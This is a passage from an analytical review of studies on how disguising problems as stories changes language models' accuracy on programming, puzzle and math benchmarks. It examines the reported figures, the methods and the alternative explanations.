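Unequal weighting of the families doesn't seem to fully explain the mismatch, because the figures also disagree within a single family. For the easy version of the matching problem, which asks for a way to pair up two sets of items, accuracy reportedly started at 55.0% and fell by 7.3 points, yet the average over all statements in that family is 69.6%. The average could be this high if the search produced more statements from versions that the models kept solving, but that would make the low NP-complete average harder to explain.

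The sizes of the reported drops are therefore best treated as approximate. It is more certain that disguise lowers accuracy, since accuracy fell in every family and at nearly every step of the search.

### How much of the drop comes from disguise

A program can fail a rewritten problem even when the model has recovered the kernel problem from the story. In one example, "Workbench Layout", the task is to arrange 50 items in a line so that connected items are close together. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read the input properly and found a correct method, but its program ran out of memory because it needed a table with an entry for every subset of the 50 items, about 1.1 quadrillion entries.

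Other failures have even less to do with the story. Llama-4-Scout's program for a routing problem used SciPy, a scientific package that wasn't installed on the test machine, so it crashed before reading any input. The program's method was also wrong.

Crashes from malformed code and misread input account for about a third of failed test cases on the NP-complete problems, which is enough to affect the results. This share is an estimate, because the automatic grader recorded crashes as wrong answers. Sayeedi and colleagues reran 300 of the recorded wrong answers, found that 170 were crashes, and applied the proportions to the rest.

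To say how much of the *drop* these faults explain, one would need to know how often they occurred on the seeds, and the paper doesn't report that. A rough range is still possible. The failure rate on NP-complete problems rose from 38.6% on the seeds to 58.1% on the last rewrites. If these faults caused a third of the failures at both stages, they explain about 6 of the 19.5 points. If they never occurred on the seeds, they explain about 19 points, or nearly the whole drop. (This treats the shares of failed test cases as if they were shares of failed problems.)

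The disguise may well cause a model to misread the input, because the rewrites describe the input format indirectly. But this error shows that the model missed a detail of the required input or output format, not that it failed to recognize the problem. Malformed code often results from a model reaching its output limit. Longer problem statements might make this more common, but so might long reasoning about any hard problem.

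The easy problems give clearer evidence. Crashes of all kinds make up only 23.2% of failures on them, so by the same rough calculation, crashes explain at most about 10 points of the 29.6-point drop. Most of the drop must come from wrong answers and programs that were too slow. We would expect these failures from a solver that doesn't notice that a fast method applies, but a misleading or ambiguous story could also cause them.

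Increasing the time limit from 1 to 10 seconds raised average accuracy on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Therefore, few programs failed only because they were slightly too slow. Many of those that timed out used searches whose running time grows exponentially, so the extra nine seconds didn't help them.

The effect of adversarial selection is harder to estimate. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was on the panel, solved 43.4% of the NP-complete problems and 73.7% of the easy ones. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was not on the panel and did no better overall, solving 39.3% and 76.4%. This suggests that the difficulty of the rewrites isn't specific to the older model. But the two models are closely related, and they may have been scored on different sets of statements.

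A better test would compare the last rewrites with ordinary ones of the same length, written without feedback from any model. If the ordinary rewrites lowered accuracy nearly as much, selection would explain little of the drop. Sayeedi and colleagues include no such comparison, so the drops of 29.6 and 19.5 points measure how much a search guided by model feedback can lower the accuracy of a mixed group of models, rather than the effect of simply retelling a problem.

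### Rewritten logic puzzles

Disguise also lowers scores on problems that involve no programming. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,108 puzzles of four kinds. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, when it received only the question.

| Puzzle | How the rewrite changes it | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
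| Logical deduction | Restates premises with extra negations and conditions | 98% | 56% |
| Family relations | Replaces a direct relation with a chain of relatives | 52% | 46% (short chain), 45% (long chain) |
| Number series | Replaces numbers with names or codes | 77% | 60% |
| Directions | Adds detours that cancel out | 64% | 44% |

Across the four kinds of puzzle, GPT-5 lost an average of 27% of its original score, o4-mini lost 21%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without its reasoning mode, lost 47.5%.

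Borah and colleagues describe the rewrites as logically equivalent, but some of their own examples are not. One replaces "Humans are mammals" with a sentence denying that if anything exists that isn't an animal, then some human isn't a mammal. A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the new sentence means that something exists that isn't an animal and that every human is a mammal. The original means only that every human is a mammal.

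The new premise is stronger than the original, so any conclusion that followed from the original still follows. But the extra claim could settle a question that the original premises left open. Two people checked the rewritten premises. Prover9, a program that proves logical statements, had checked an earlier step, in which GPT-4o simplified the original wording.

The family puzzles have a similar fault. In one rewrite, "A is the brother of B" becomes "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B". The two statements agree if the sister-in-law is married to B's brother, but she could also be the sister of B's spouse, in which case A is not B's brother.

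The number puzzles test something different. In an example of the simplest version, the series 2, 4, 6, 8 becomes Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn. These are the second, fourth, fifth and sixth planets from the sun, so a sensible reader without the conversion table would decode the series as 2, 4, 5, 6. The most extreme version replaces each number with its MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that is easy to calculate from the number but very hard to reverse. A solver can decode it by calculating hashes for likely numbers until one matches, or by recalling the hashes of small numbers, so this kind of test can reward memorisation.

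The direction puzzles are equivalent, at least in the published example. Walking 5 km north and 3 km east leads to the same place as walking 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. But the solver must track six moves instead of two. A lower score could come from an arithmetic slip in the longer calculation, as with the monster puzzles that people found hard because each move took more effort.

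Two undergraduates reportedly averaged up to 99% on both the original and the rewritten puzzles. This suggests people could usually work out the intended answer despite the faulty wording, though they would presumably have needed a computer or a conversion table to decode the hashes.

The gap also depends on the prompt. On the deduction puzzles, it was 42 points when GPT-5 received only the question and 21 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The gap shrank mostly because accuracy on the originals fell from 98% to 82%, while accuracy on the rewrites rose only from 56% to 61%. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model handles disguise better.

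Borah and colleagues also argue that rewriting makes models rely more on memory. They tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a method that estimates from the model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. On the family puzzles, the test's score rose from 55–60% for the originals to as much as 82% for the rewrites. But the rewrites were new, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training. Their odd, repetitive wording more likely explains the higher scores.

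### Consistency in the newest models

None of these experiments includes the GPT-6 models. The closest recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 very simple questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Only some of the questions include images. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

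The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and variations, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

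Occasional random errors could produce much the same result as sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any version correctly, whatever the wording. Its chance of getting four in a row right is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. At 96% and 98%, the figures are 85% and 92%. The five best models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, so most of their inconsistency may be unrelated to the differences between versions.

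The test also differs from comparing a kernel problem with its rewrite, because changing the objects or layout can change the answer, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. To find out whether wording matters, one would have to ask each version several times and check whether a model's answers vary less within a version than across versions. For the text questions, that comparison could show whether the newest models still have a presentation gap on tasks they can otherwise do almost perfectly.

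## Experiments in which a story raises accuracy

In some experiments, solvers did better on stories than on the original text. The most detailed example is *StoryCoder*, in which models rewrote programming problems as stories to make them easier to solve.

### Stories written to help the solver

The rewriter first assigns the problem to one of eight categories, such as graph algorithms or dynamic programming (a method that builds an answer from stored answers to smaller versions of the problem). It then picks a genre and writes a three-part story covering the task, the constraints, and the example inputs and outputs. Under its prompt, the rewriter must not solve the problem, but it must introduce the chosen algorithm in the story and explain how it works.

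In one problem, a robot crosses a grid from corner to corner, gaining coins in some cells and losing them to robbers in others. It can neutralise up to two robbers, and the solver has to find the largest total the robot can finish with. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned this into a science-fiction story about "Pathfinder Unit 7", which collects crystals in a ruined city in 2342. The overview ends by calling the task "a classic dynamic programming puzzle".

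Each problem gets five stories. The solver writes one program from each story alone and another from each story with the original statement attached, which makes ten programs. The score is pass@10, so the solver gets credit if any of the ten is correct. For the baseline, it writes ten programs from the original statement.

The table shows average pass@10 for three commercial models, which wrote their own stories, and eight open models, which were given stories written by Gemini. The test used 105 problems from HumanEval, 175 from LiveCodeBench, and 265 from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

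| Problems | Solvers | Original text | With stories | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Commercial | 92.7% | 94.9% | 2.2 | 2.4% |
| HumanEval | Open | 81.3% | 89.8% | 8.5 | 10.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Commercial | 45.7% | 50.7% | 5.0 | 10.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Open | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.9 | 22.2% |
| Codeforces | Commercial | 48.7% | 56.4% | 7.7 | 15.8% |
| Codeforces | Open | 19.0% | 28.6% | 9.6 | 50.7% |

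The researchers report an average gain of 18.7%, which matches the mean of the six relative gains. The mean absolute gain is about 6.5 percentage points. Relative gains look largest where the baseline is low, as with the open models on Codeforces.

### Ten chances with ten different prompts

Varying the attempts can raise pass@10 even when the typical program gets worse. Suppose a solver always writes the same program for the same text, and solves 40 of 100 original problems whether it gets one attempt or ten. Now suppose that each attempt uses a new story and has a one-in-five chance of solving any given problem. A single attempt will solve only about 20 problems, but ten attempts will solve about 89, because 1 − 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.89.

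The real baseline had some of this problem. The researchers generated the code at a temperature of 0.2, a low setting that makes a model's answers to the same prompt similar. On LiveCodeBench, going from five ordinary attempts to ten raised the open models' average by only about one point.

On Codeforces, most of the commercial models' gain from stories appeared only when the researchers pooled attempts from two kinds of prompt. With five attempts, the models solved 43.8% of the problems from the original text, 44.5% from the stories alone, and 45.9% from the stories with the original attached. Pooling the two sets of story attempts raised the score to 56.4%, compared with 48.7% for ten attempts from the original text, a gain of 7.7 points.

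For these models, replacing the original text with a story raised the five-attempt average by less than one point on every benchmark. The averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On Codeforces, GPT-4.1-mini rose from 34.6% to 42.3%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 44.6% to 32.5%. With only one to four attempts, stories did not reliably yield higher accuracy than the original text.

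Variety can't explain the whole gain, because the open models gained more from Gemini's stories even with five attempts. With the stories alone, their average rose from 25.3% to 28.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 15.6% to 21.4% on Codeforces. There were exceptions here too, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 79.0% to 57.1% on HumanEval.

### Hints and stronger rewriters

If the rewriter chose the right algorithm, a story that explains it gives the solver part of the answer. The solvers seem to have used these hints. When Gemini worked from stories, its correct programs were more likely to use the rewriter's chosen algorithm.

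To test how much the hint mattered, the researchers removed the steps in which the rewriter names an algorithm and a genre. Without them, the open models averaged 30.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.2% for the full method and 26.4% for the original text. On Codeforces, nearly all of the gain remained. Naming an algorithm and a genre therefore accounts for only a small part of the improvement, although a capable rewriter could still describe a useful method without being asked to choose one.

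The robot problem suggests that a story may also help a model apply a problem's rules correctly, as well as choose an algorithm. Gemini's program for the original text already used dynamic programming, but it wrongly awarded the robot the coins that a neutralised robber would have stolen. Neutralising the robber should only have prevented the loss. The program Gemini wrote from the story handled this correctly, though one pair of programs can't show that the story made the difference.

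The open models also had help from a stronger model, Gemini, which wrote the stories. Gemini solved 53.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems from the original text, about twice the open models' average, so they may have benefited from its better understanding of the problems. Stories by other models helped less, as the table shows.

| Rewriter | Open models' average on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 26.4% |
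| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 28.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% |

When open models write the stories, the 5.9-point gain shrinks to between a slight loss and a 3.0-point gain. The Qwen and Mistral figures are less certain because those models often failed to follow the story format, and the researchers scored only the cases with enough usable stories. On the easier HumanEval problems, stories by the three open models did about as well as Gemini's, raising the average from 81.3% to between 87.8% and 90.7%. GPT-4.1-mini's stories raised it only to about 83%.

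Paraphrasing the problems did little to raise accuracy. The open models averaged 27.2% on LiveCodeBench with paraphrases, and 27.6% when five paraphrases were put into one prompt. They reached 29.9% with Story of Thought, an earlier storytelling method designed for multiple-choice questions. Elaborating the problem seems to help, even without instructions designed for programming.

The benefit was small for newer models. With five attempts and the original statement attached to every story, GPT-5.4-mini solved 53.7% of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems instead of 51.4%, a gain of four problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three more problems and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved one more.

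### Shuffled parts and unsuitable genres

The researchers ran two tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out whether a coherent story matters. In the first, they combined the overview, constraints and examples from three different stories about the same problem. The overview might be about a robot, the constraints about a merchant and the examples about a wizard. The model was less accurate with these mixtures than with complete stories, but still more accurate than with the original text. Much of the benefit therefore came from the content of the separate parts and didn't depend on a shared plot.

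In the second test, the rewriter had to use one of 20 unsuitable genres, including a tax return, a divorce decree and a gravestone inscription. Accuracy was lower than when the rewriter chose the genre. The researchers conclude that models have a preferred kind of narrative, and report that Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini often chose fantasy adventures while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose mathematical mysteries.

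A simpler explanation is that some of these genres make a problem hard to describe. A gravestone inscription leaves little room for input limits and two worked examples, so the rewriter may have left out or obscured part of the problem. Checking whether readers can recover every rule from the unsuitable versions could help distinguish the two explanations.

Another test supports the idea that good stories make details explicit. Removing all the worked examples lowered Gemini's pass@10 from 60.0% to 35.1% on the original Codeforces problems, but only from 67.6% to 57.4% on the story versions. The stories may have explained in words what a solver would otherwise have to infer from the examples. But if the rewriter had the examples when it wrote the stories, it could have used them to clarify the rest of the text.

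### Answering without writing a program

The experiment on presentation in *The Imitation Game* sets a different task. The solver receives a problem with a specific input and has to work out the answer itself, but doesn't have to write a program. For instance, two rabbits might start at positions 0 and 12 and hop towards each other, one at 1 unit per second and the other at 3. The correct answer is that they meet after 3 seconds.

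The researchers compared four versions of Codeforces problems. The second removes the contest's story and leaves a short description of the task. The third puts that description into a new everyday setting, drawn from an educational web page, and removes terms that suggest programming. For the fourth, a model wrote the final question with few restrictions.

| Version | Correct answers | Attempts to write code | Correct when no code was written |
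|---|---|---|---|
| Original Codeforces text | 23.8% | 38.7% | 27.2% |
| Story stripped out | 34.4% | 29.9% | 36.0% |
| New everyday story | 42.2% | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| Freely written question | 61.8% | 0.8% | 62.0% |

The solver was a Qwen3 model, but its size is unclear because it is given as 32B in the paper's text and 8B in the table's caption.

Many Codeforces problems already come with a story, so the experiment often compares one story with another. Removing the old story raised accuracy by 10.6 points, and adding the new one raised it by another 7.8. If the stripped text is the kernel problem, the new story's presentation gap is +7.8 points.

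The researchers argue that contest wording leads the model to reconstruct a memorised program instead of working through the input. The fall in code-writing from 38.7% to 0.7% is good evidence that the new stories changed the model's approach. But this change explains only part of the gain, because accuracy also rose from 27.2% to 42.4% among answers without code. The real difference may be larger, since the model wrote code least often on the easiest problems, so those problems were probably overrepresented among its code-free answers to the original text.

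The effect also depended on difficulty. Codeforces gives harder problems higher ratings. On problems rated below 1200, the model scored 55.1% on the stripped text, 48.6% on the new story and 46.6% on the original text. On problems rated 2000 or more, it scored 24.4% on the stripped text and 40.6% on the new story. The researchers suggest that a story distracts the model when it can already solve the problem, but helps on harder problems by discouraging it from trying to recall code.

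Easier inputs could also produce this pattern. From the easiest to the hardest group, accuracy fell by 33.6 points on the original text but by only 8 on the new stories. Contest problems are often hard because a program has to handle very large inputs, and the same problem may be easy to solve for a list of four numbers. When the researchers tested the story format with different inputs, accuracy on problems rated 2400 or more was 24.1% with official test cases and 48.4% with small, simple ones. The rewriter also tends to choose simple numbers, and the researchers attribute the high score on freely written questions to easy test cases. Unless the original, stripped and story versions all used the same inputs, some of the apparent benefit of the story may come from its simpler numbers.

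### Two sets of results that disagree

Roh and colleagues tested nine models on seven rewritten versions of each of 100 LeetCode problems. They report changes in accuracy ranging from −42.1 to +35.3 percentage points. Two of the seven kinds of edit reverse or alter the task, so the table covers only the other five.

| Edit | Average change | Largest drop | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | +8.8 | −26.6 | +25.7 |
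| Changed examples | +8.4 | −27.1 | +35.3 |
| Game-like challenge | +2.0 | −40.0 | +18.8 |
| Distracting constraints | −1.8 | −42.1 | +18.6 |
| Change of domain | −9.3 | −54.3 | +9.3 |

The largest drop is 54.3 points, more than the summary states. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop for every kind of edit, and without it the average for stories would be +13.2. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain in every row except the last. It also wrote the rewrites, so its own wording may have been unusually easy for it to follow.

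By these figures, stories helped eight of the nine models, but the paper's scores by difficulty contradict this. Of the 100 problems, 33 were easy, 50 medium and 17 hard. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 31, 48 and 15 of them as stories, a total of 94, compared with 95 in the original wording. The first set of results instead gives it 97.37% on stories, a gain of 2.4 points. When the scores for all nine models are added up by difficulty, seven did worse on stories, and the average change was about −8 points.

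The two sets of results probably measure different things. One attempt at each of 100 problems should give a whole-number percentage, as it does for the original wording, but the results for the rewrites include 97.37%. The higher figures may be the share of individual test cases passed, which would give partial credit to a program that passes only some of them. If so, comparing them with a baseline that requires a program to pass every test makes the rewrites look better than they are. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that stories help.

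One of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures shows how a small misreading can lower accuracy. The task was to count passengers over 60, with each age given by two characters at a fixed position in a longer record. Claude read the correct characters in the original version but started one character too late in the game-like version. The rest of its method was the same. Roh and colleagues link such failures to the disappearance of explanatory comments from Claude's code, but the wrong starting position is enough to explain this one.

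### Rewriting in both directions

An earlier benchmark, *PECC* (Haller, Golde and Akbik, 2024), helps to separate the effect of a story from the effect of rewriting. It uses 392 problems from Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles set in a Christmas story, and 806 from Project Euler, a site with short mathematical problems. The researchers rewrote the Advent of Code stories as neutral statements and the Project Euler problems as stories. If stories help in general, models should be more accurate on the story versions in both collections.

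The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the seven models solved within three attempts.

| Model | Advent of Code: original story | Advent of Code: neutral rewrite | Project Euler: original statement | Project Euler: story rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.0% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.3% | 46.3% | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| Codey | 21.2% | 17.6% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
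| Mixtral | 15.3% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |

Models generally did better with the original wording, whether or not it was a story. With three attempts, this was true of all seven models in both collections, apart from one tie. With a single attempt, however, Claude 3 Haiku and Codey did better on the neutral versions of Advent of Code.

Haller and colleagues suggest that narratives provide useful context in Advent of Code but make the precise problems in Project Euler ambiguous. Familiarity with the original text would explain both results. The researchers confirmed that several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, had been trained on the Advent of Code puzzles, because the models could reproduce a puzzle when given its year and day. Rewriting errors would also favour the originals in both collections, since a shorter version of a long puzzle can easily omit one of its many small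 rules.

Repeating the comparison with puzzles published after the models' training cutoffs would help to separate these explanations.

### Why stories help in some experiments and hurt in others

The stories in *StoryCoder* are meant to explain the method, while P2NPCBench's rewriter removes whatever helped earlier solvers recognise it. P2NPCBench's checks would have rejected the story about Pathfinder Unit 7 because it names an algorithm. Given these opposite purposes, it is unsurprising that accuracy rose in *StoryCoder* and fell on P2NPCBench.

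| Experiment | Purpose of the story | Is the original text attached? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StoryCoder* | Explain the problem and a suitable method | In half the attempts | Any of ten programs passes |
| *The Imitation Game* | Remove signs of a programming contest | No | The answer for one input is correct |
| EHOP | Present a textbook problem as an everyday task | No | The answer is the best possible |
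| P2NPCBench | Remove cues that solvers relied on | No | One program passes every test |

A story that helps with some problems and hurts with others can still raise the score if a problem counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, because failures caused by bad stories don't cancel the successes from good ones. When the solver gets only one attempt at one version, a bad story can lower the score. Attaching the original statement reduces this risk, since a solver that can't follow the story can ignore it.

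The starting texts also differ in quality. Original Codeforces statements can be cluttered or terse, so a rewriter can improve them. In *The Imitation Game*, removing the old story produced more than half of the total gain. EHOP starts from clear textbook descriptions, which a story is more likely to obscure than to clarify.

Finally, removing a familiar phrase that prompts recall can help or hurt, depending on whether recall is useful for the task. If the task is to write a standard program, the phrase can lead the solver straight to it, so a story without the phrase may lower its score. If the solver has to work out one answer by hand, the phrase can lead it to waste effort on code. Similarly, on EHOP's inverted colouring problem, DeepSeek-R1 often applied the usual rule when given the textbook wording but almost never when given a story. A gain in accuracy from a story can therefore be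 as much a sign of dependence on familiar wording as a drop.

A more direct comparison would use one rewriter and one set of new problems, with two stories of equal length for each problem, one that explains a suitable method and one that doesn't. Giving solvers a single attempt at each story and at the original text would show how much of the gain comes from the explanation and how much from the story itself.

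## Recognising the problem and solving it

A solver that fails a rewrite may not have recovered the kernel problem, or it may have recovered it and then failed to solve it. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, the people who needed a hint had the first kind of trouble. An accuracy score mixes the two, but a simple formula separates them. Suppose a solver recognises the kernel problem with probability r. It succeeds with probability a when it has recognised the problem and with probability b when it hasn't. Then

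accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

The last term is there because a solver can sometimes work out an answer directly from the story.

Suppose a, the solver's accuracy on problems it recognises, is 90%, and b, its accuracy on problems it doesn't recognise, is 20%. If it recognises 95% of the plainly worded problems, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 86.5%. If a disguise lowers recognition to 60%, overall accuracy falls by 24.5 percentage points, to 62%, even though the solver is just as good at solving the problems it recognises.

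The 62% accuracy alone isn't enough to tell what went wrong. Accuracy would fall just as far if recognition stayed at 95% and *a* fell from 90% to about 64%, perhaps because the story left the model too few tokens to finish its reasoning. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring recognition directly.

### Mathematics problems in realistic stories

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both steps in *From Abstract to Contextual*. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and from the harder part of MATH-500, a selection from MATH. OpenAI's o1-mini turned each problem into a realistic story. It also wrote a harder version of each AIME problem, in which the reader has to deduce some of the conditions. Three experts then reviewed every item, partly by writing down the mathematical problem from the story alone.

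One AIME problem is to count the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187, then give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. In the harder version, the numbers are steps taken by three drones. The text describes the limit only as a power of 3 that allows 250 steps but not 2,000, which leaves 729. But the steps must stay *below* the limit, whereas the original allows 729 itself. Taken literally, this wording changes the answer from 735 to 422, so the published illustration isn't equivalent to its original.

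The table gives some of the results for AIME 2025.

| Model | Original | Story | Story with hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 54.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2% | 39.6% | 33.8% |

The first three models had one attempt per problem, so GPT-5's 10-point drop on the stories amounts to three problems. Across the 15 models that Cao and colleagues classify as proprietary, accuracy fell by an average of 13 points on the stories and 20 on the harder versions. For 46 open models, they report average drops of 13 and 34 points. The 34 is probably too high, because the 28 open models in their main results lost about 26 points on the harder versions. For the overall average to be 34, the other 18 would need to have lost about 46 points on average, as much as the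 worst of the 28.

The researchers had GPT-5 classify the errors in wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. About 80% of the answers contained a mistake in formulating the problem, that is, in translating the story into mathematics. Mistakes in calculation or logic were much rarer. However, the analysis covered only problems that the same model had solved in their original version, which excludes most problems that were too hard for the model in any form. Formulation mistakes therefore probably account for a smaller share of all errors.

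Some of the errors also come from how the stories are worded. In one example, R1 missed that a gear must take at least 10 seconds to turn once. The story says that the time for one rotation "must not exceed six rotations per minute", which compares a time with a speed.

In a more direct test, models had to write down only the mathematical problem behind each story, and o1-mini judged whether it matched the original. GPT-5 formulated 81.4% of the problems correctly and solved 82.7% of those. A much smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, formulated 48.1% correctly and solved 23.5% of those. Both steps limit accuracy, and the smaller model has more trouble solving problems than formulating them.

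These figures also give an estimate of b. On the AIME 2025 stories, GPT-5 formulated 73.3% of the problems correctly and solved 79.2% of those. Its overall accuracy was also about 73%, so it must have solved about 57% of the problems it formulated wrongly. That is surprisingly high if a model must formulate a problem correctly to solve it, as Cao and colleagues conclude. The likely reason is that the formulations and solutions came from separate replies, and a model can misstate a problem in one reply and understand it in the next. The judge also makes mistakes, since it agreed with people only a little over 90% of the time.

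Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 53.9% to 48.9% when it first restated the problems plainly and then solved its restatements. Qwen3-14B's fell from 57.7% to 56.2%. A solver that is given only the restatement can't go back to the story to correct a mistake.

### Recovering a problem without naming it

A solver can recover a problem's structure without knowing its name. In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) disguised Sudoku and ten problems from CSPLib, a public library of constraint problems. They asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 to describe each one in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraint problems that a separate program solves. They counted an answer as correct if it clearly attempted the intended problem, even if some constraints were wrong, so the score comes close to measuring recognition.

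The three models together got 30 of 33 right from the original descriptions and 22 of 33 from the new stories. In one story, drones deliver to several zones at different times. All three models recognised this as a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. In another story, beacons along a path stood in for the marks of a Golomb ruler, in which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. R1 named the Golomb ruler, while Claude described the problem correctly without naming it. Counting how often a solver names the problem, as Duchnowski and colleagues did with R1's reasoning, can therefore underestimate how often it recognises the problem.

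When Pellegrino and Mauro added a distracting sentence to each story, the total fell to 10 of 33. For the beacon story, they wrote that beacons could differ in range and cost. GPT-4 and Claude added a constraint on cost, while R1 again identified the Golomb ruler and ignored the distraction.

But some of these sentences plausibly change the task. In one story about research teams, the coordinator wants each team "to be as interdisciplinary as possible". All three models added a rule to that effect and were marked wrong. A careful human might have added it too. In such cases, a solver scores higher by recognising the textbook problem and ignoring a requirement stated in the text.

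### Picking out problems that share an algorithm

*AlgoSimBench*, by Li and Mooney, tests recognition without requiring a solution. Each of its 402 questions presents a programming contest problem and four others, and the model has to choose which of the four needs the most similar algorithm. Random guessing would score 25%.

The questions were designed so that similar wording points to the wrong answer. Experts had labelled the problems with specific techniques, such as "minimum spanning tree". The correct option has exactly the same labels as the reference problem but the least similar text of the candidates. The three distractors share no labels with the reference problem but have very similar wording. In one question, the reference problem is about friends who can each move one house along a street. A distractor is about friends meeting on a straight road, and the correct answer is about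 cats and coloured ribbons.

Standard text-matching programs chose the right problem 7% to 22% of the time from the statements, which is worse than guessing, as intended. Given correct solutions by expert programmers instead, they scored 33% to 43%. The next table shows how well some of the twelve language models did with different information about the five problems.

| Model | Problem statements | Model's own summaries | Model's own attempted solutions, in English | Expert solutions |
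|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 65.9% | 63.4% | 74.4% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 57.7% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.2% | 45.0% | 54.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 38.1% | 53.2% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.9% | 24.1% | 26.4% | 29.6% |

The twelve models averaged about 45% when comparing the problem statements and 54.8% when comparing attempted solutions. Summaries that left out the story didn't help on average, so the models were evidently not just distracted by it. Attempting to solve each problem did help, even though many attempts failed. Qwen3-8B solved only 17.9% of the problems, yet comparing its own programs raised its score from 47.5% to 57.0%. A failed attempt can still help because a program with a bug may use the right method.

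Li and Mooney conclude that recognising an algorithm and solving a problem are fairly independent skills. They found no significant correlation between a problem's difficulty rating and the models' errors (−0.15, p = 0.45). But the p-value implies that they calculated the correlation from fewer than 30 data points, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The test is also less strict than recovering a kernel problem. Two problems with the same labels need similar techniques, but a program for one usually won't solve the other. A model that compares problems badly might still find the right algorithm when solving one of them.

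### Finding a solved problem to imitate

If a solver has trouble recognising a disguised problem, a separate program could do it instead and supply a solved example. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, built a retrieval model for this purpose, called SolveRank. They illustrate the difficulty with three short problems:

- choose the most expensive gift you can afford from a sorted list
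- choose a set of gifts with the highest total price within a budget
- choose the most powerful energy crystal that doesn't exceed a spaceship's safety limit.

The two gift problems look alike, but the one about a set of gifts is a knapsack problem. The crystal problem has the same solution as the problem about a single gift.

SolveRank turns each problem statement into a list of numbers, called a vector, and treats two problems as similar when the dot product of their vectors is large. To train it, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write five new stories for each problem and GPT-4o check them. The check was fairly lenient, since it asked only whether two problems had the same core abstraction and typical solution. For each problem, training then compares a retelling with 25 other problems, of which five have similar wording and 20 are random. If s⁺ is the similarity to the retelling and each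 s⁻ is the similarity to one of the others, training reduces

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))],

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the scores differ. With τ = 1 and a single unrelated problem, the value is 0.69 when both similarities are 2, and 0.13 when the similarity to the retelling rises to 4. Training therefore moves retellings closer together and pushes apart problems that merely sound alike.

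When SolveRank searched for retellings of a given problem, its first result was correct 68.2% of the time, compared with 13.1% for BM25, a standard keyword search. But R1 wrote both the training and test retellings, and the problems came from the same collection, so SolveRank may have learned to recognise R1's retellings better than anyone else's.

The benefit to solvers is much less clear. The table shows how many of 342 contest problems GPT-4o solved with different examples in its prompt, calculated from the published percentages.

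| Source of the examples | Easy (222) | Medium (84) | Hard (36) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 178 | 31 | 5 | 214 |
| Random choice | 161 | 36 | 4 | 201 |
| BM25 | 166 | 38 | 4 | 208 |
| SolveRank | 171 | 37 | 6 | 214 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the harder problems, where SolveRank raised the number solved from 36 to 43 of 120. But random examples raised it to 40 and keyword search to 42, so most of the gain came from having any example at all. GPT-4o also solved seven fewer easy problems with SolveRank's examples, which cancelled the gain.

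Li and Mooney found a similarly small benefit when they used attempted solutions to choose examples. On 307 olympiad problems, GPT-4o solved 19.9% with a matched example and 17.9% with a random one, a difference of about six problems.

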